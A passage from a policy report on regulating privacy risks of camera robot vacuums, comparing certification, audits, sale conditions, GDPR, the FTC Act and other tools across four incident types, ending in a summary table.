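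Certifying companies instead of products doesn't solve the problem. In April 2026, South Korea announced an overhaul of its certificate for companies' security and privacy management after a series of security incidents at certified firms. According to Shin & Kim's *정부, 유출사고 예방 위해 ISMSISMS-P 인증제도 전면 개편* (2026), the government plans to require more companies to obtain the certificate, inspect them more thoroughly and check on them afterwards.

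An independent auditor could check more than a customer can, because the auditor can read access logs and training records that customers cannot see. Suppose a company claims to have removed every deleted visit from its next training run but has missed 5% of them. An auditor who picks 60 deleted visits at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in the training data (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). With ten, the chance is about 40%. The auditor would need a complete list of deletion requests, which again has to come from the company.

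Auditors can also examine the wrong things. A 2011 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to have regular outside privacy assessments. PwC, which Facebook chose and paid, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were effective, although the assessment period included part of the Cambridge Analytica affair. An audit of a robot maker would be more credible if a regulator chose the auditor and the questions, and if the company had to publish at least a summary.

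### Conditions on the sale of a company

When regulators attach conditions to a company's sale, they usually do so to protect competition or national security. EU competition concerns helped end Amazon's bid for iRobot, and iRobot Safe is meant to keep Americans' data away from a Chinese owner. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give companies linked to China access to certain kinds of bulk personal data. The rule covers biometric identifiers from more than 1,000 Americans or precise locations from more than 1,000 devices, but it doesn't list floor plans by name.

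American bankruptcy law has a tool aimed more directly at customers, an independent consumer privacy ombudsman who can advise the court if a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way its privacy policy forbids. Neil Richards, co-author of the proposal for a duty of loyalty, was the ombudsman in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. The rule would have done little in iRobot's case, because iRobot's policy allowed it to share data with a purchaser, and Picea took over the whole company instead of buying its data separately.

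A stronger condition would hold any new owner to the promises in force when the household made the recordings and require new consent for any new use. It could also require the old owner to delete, before the sale, any recordings it no longer needed. Neither condition requires a new kind of law, but someone must have the authority to impose it and a reason to consider more than competition or China.

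### Four cases

DJI's server let one owner use their digital key to access other people's vacuums. The Cyber Resilience Act will clearly forbid such a flaw in robots sold from December 2027, but it may not prevent one, because DJI would normally assess its own product. The GDPR already requires appropriate security, and companies must report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The FTC could treat poor security as unfair. The flaw would have gone undetected under British law. A Korean-style test might have found it, but only if the testers had checked the server for it.

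Device security rules would not have stopped iRobot's contract annotators from sharing screenshots, because they didn't need to hack anything. The GDPR requires a company to choose contractors that offer sufficient safeguards and to bind them to its instructions, and a regulator could punish a company that didn't. An audit might have revealed that workers could see unblurred faces. A limit on human review like the one in the Ring order would have prevented much of the exposure, although that limit allows review with consent, and iRobot's testers had signed agreements.

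**Compulsory training footage.** Tau and Shift make recording a condition of their service. Shift is a programme of the start-up Micro AGI, according to 이's *AI 기업이 왜?* (2026). American deception law offers little protection when a company is open about this condition. The GDPR could require a real choice, and a rule like Maryland's could forbid training footage that isn't needed for the cleaning. A regulator could order a company to delete models trained on the footage only after finding that the collection was unlawful.

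If an owner uses a robot vacuum's camera to film an overnight guest, the GDPR's household exemption probably covers the owner, at least until they post the video. If the video is intimate, criminal law may apply, as it did to the Taiwanese husband. The guest could ask the manufacturer to delete its copy, but would have to know that the copy existed and prove their identity, perhaps by sending the company another photo of their face. The tools for regulating companies don't stop police from obtaining the recording with a valid warrant.

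In the table, each tool is assumed to have applied where and when the case happened. "Punished" means a regulator or court could have acted afterwards, whether or not one did.

| Tool | Security flaw: one key opens others' robots | Staff misuse: annotators share pictures | Allowed by the terms: training footage is compulsory | Household member: owner films a guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security law; EN 303 645 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
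| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Perhaps prevented; otherwise punished | Missed | Missed where the company keeps the robot and sells only cleaning | Missed |
| GDPR | Punished | Punished if safeguards were poor | Perhaps prevented | Missed for the owner; punished if the company misused its copy |
| FTC Act | Punished if security was unreasonable | Punished if the company was careless or misleading | Missed if clearly disclosed | Missed |
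| Maryland's limit on collection | Missed, though less data was exposed | Missed, though less data was exposed | Prevented, on a strict reading | Missed for the owner; perhaps prevented the company's own use |
| South Korea's voluntary certificates and product tests | Perhaps prevented if testers checked the server | Perhaps prevented by the privacy certificate; missed by security tests | Perhaps questioned by the privacy certificate, but not forbidden | Missed |
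| Model deletion order | Missed | Punished if the training was also unlawful | Punished only if the collection was unlawful | Missed |
| Independent audit | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented | Missed if the company followed its terms | Missed |
| Conditions on a company sale | Missed | Missed | Missed at first; could have prevented reuse by a new owner | Missed |
| Criminal law on intimate recording | Punished if an intruder recorded intimate images | Perhaps punished, depending on the country | Missed | Punished if the images were intimate |
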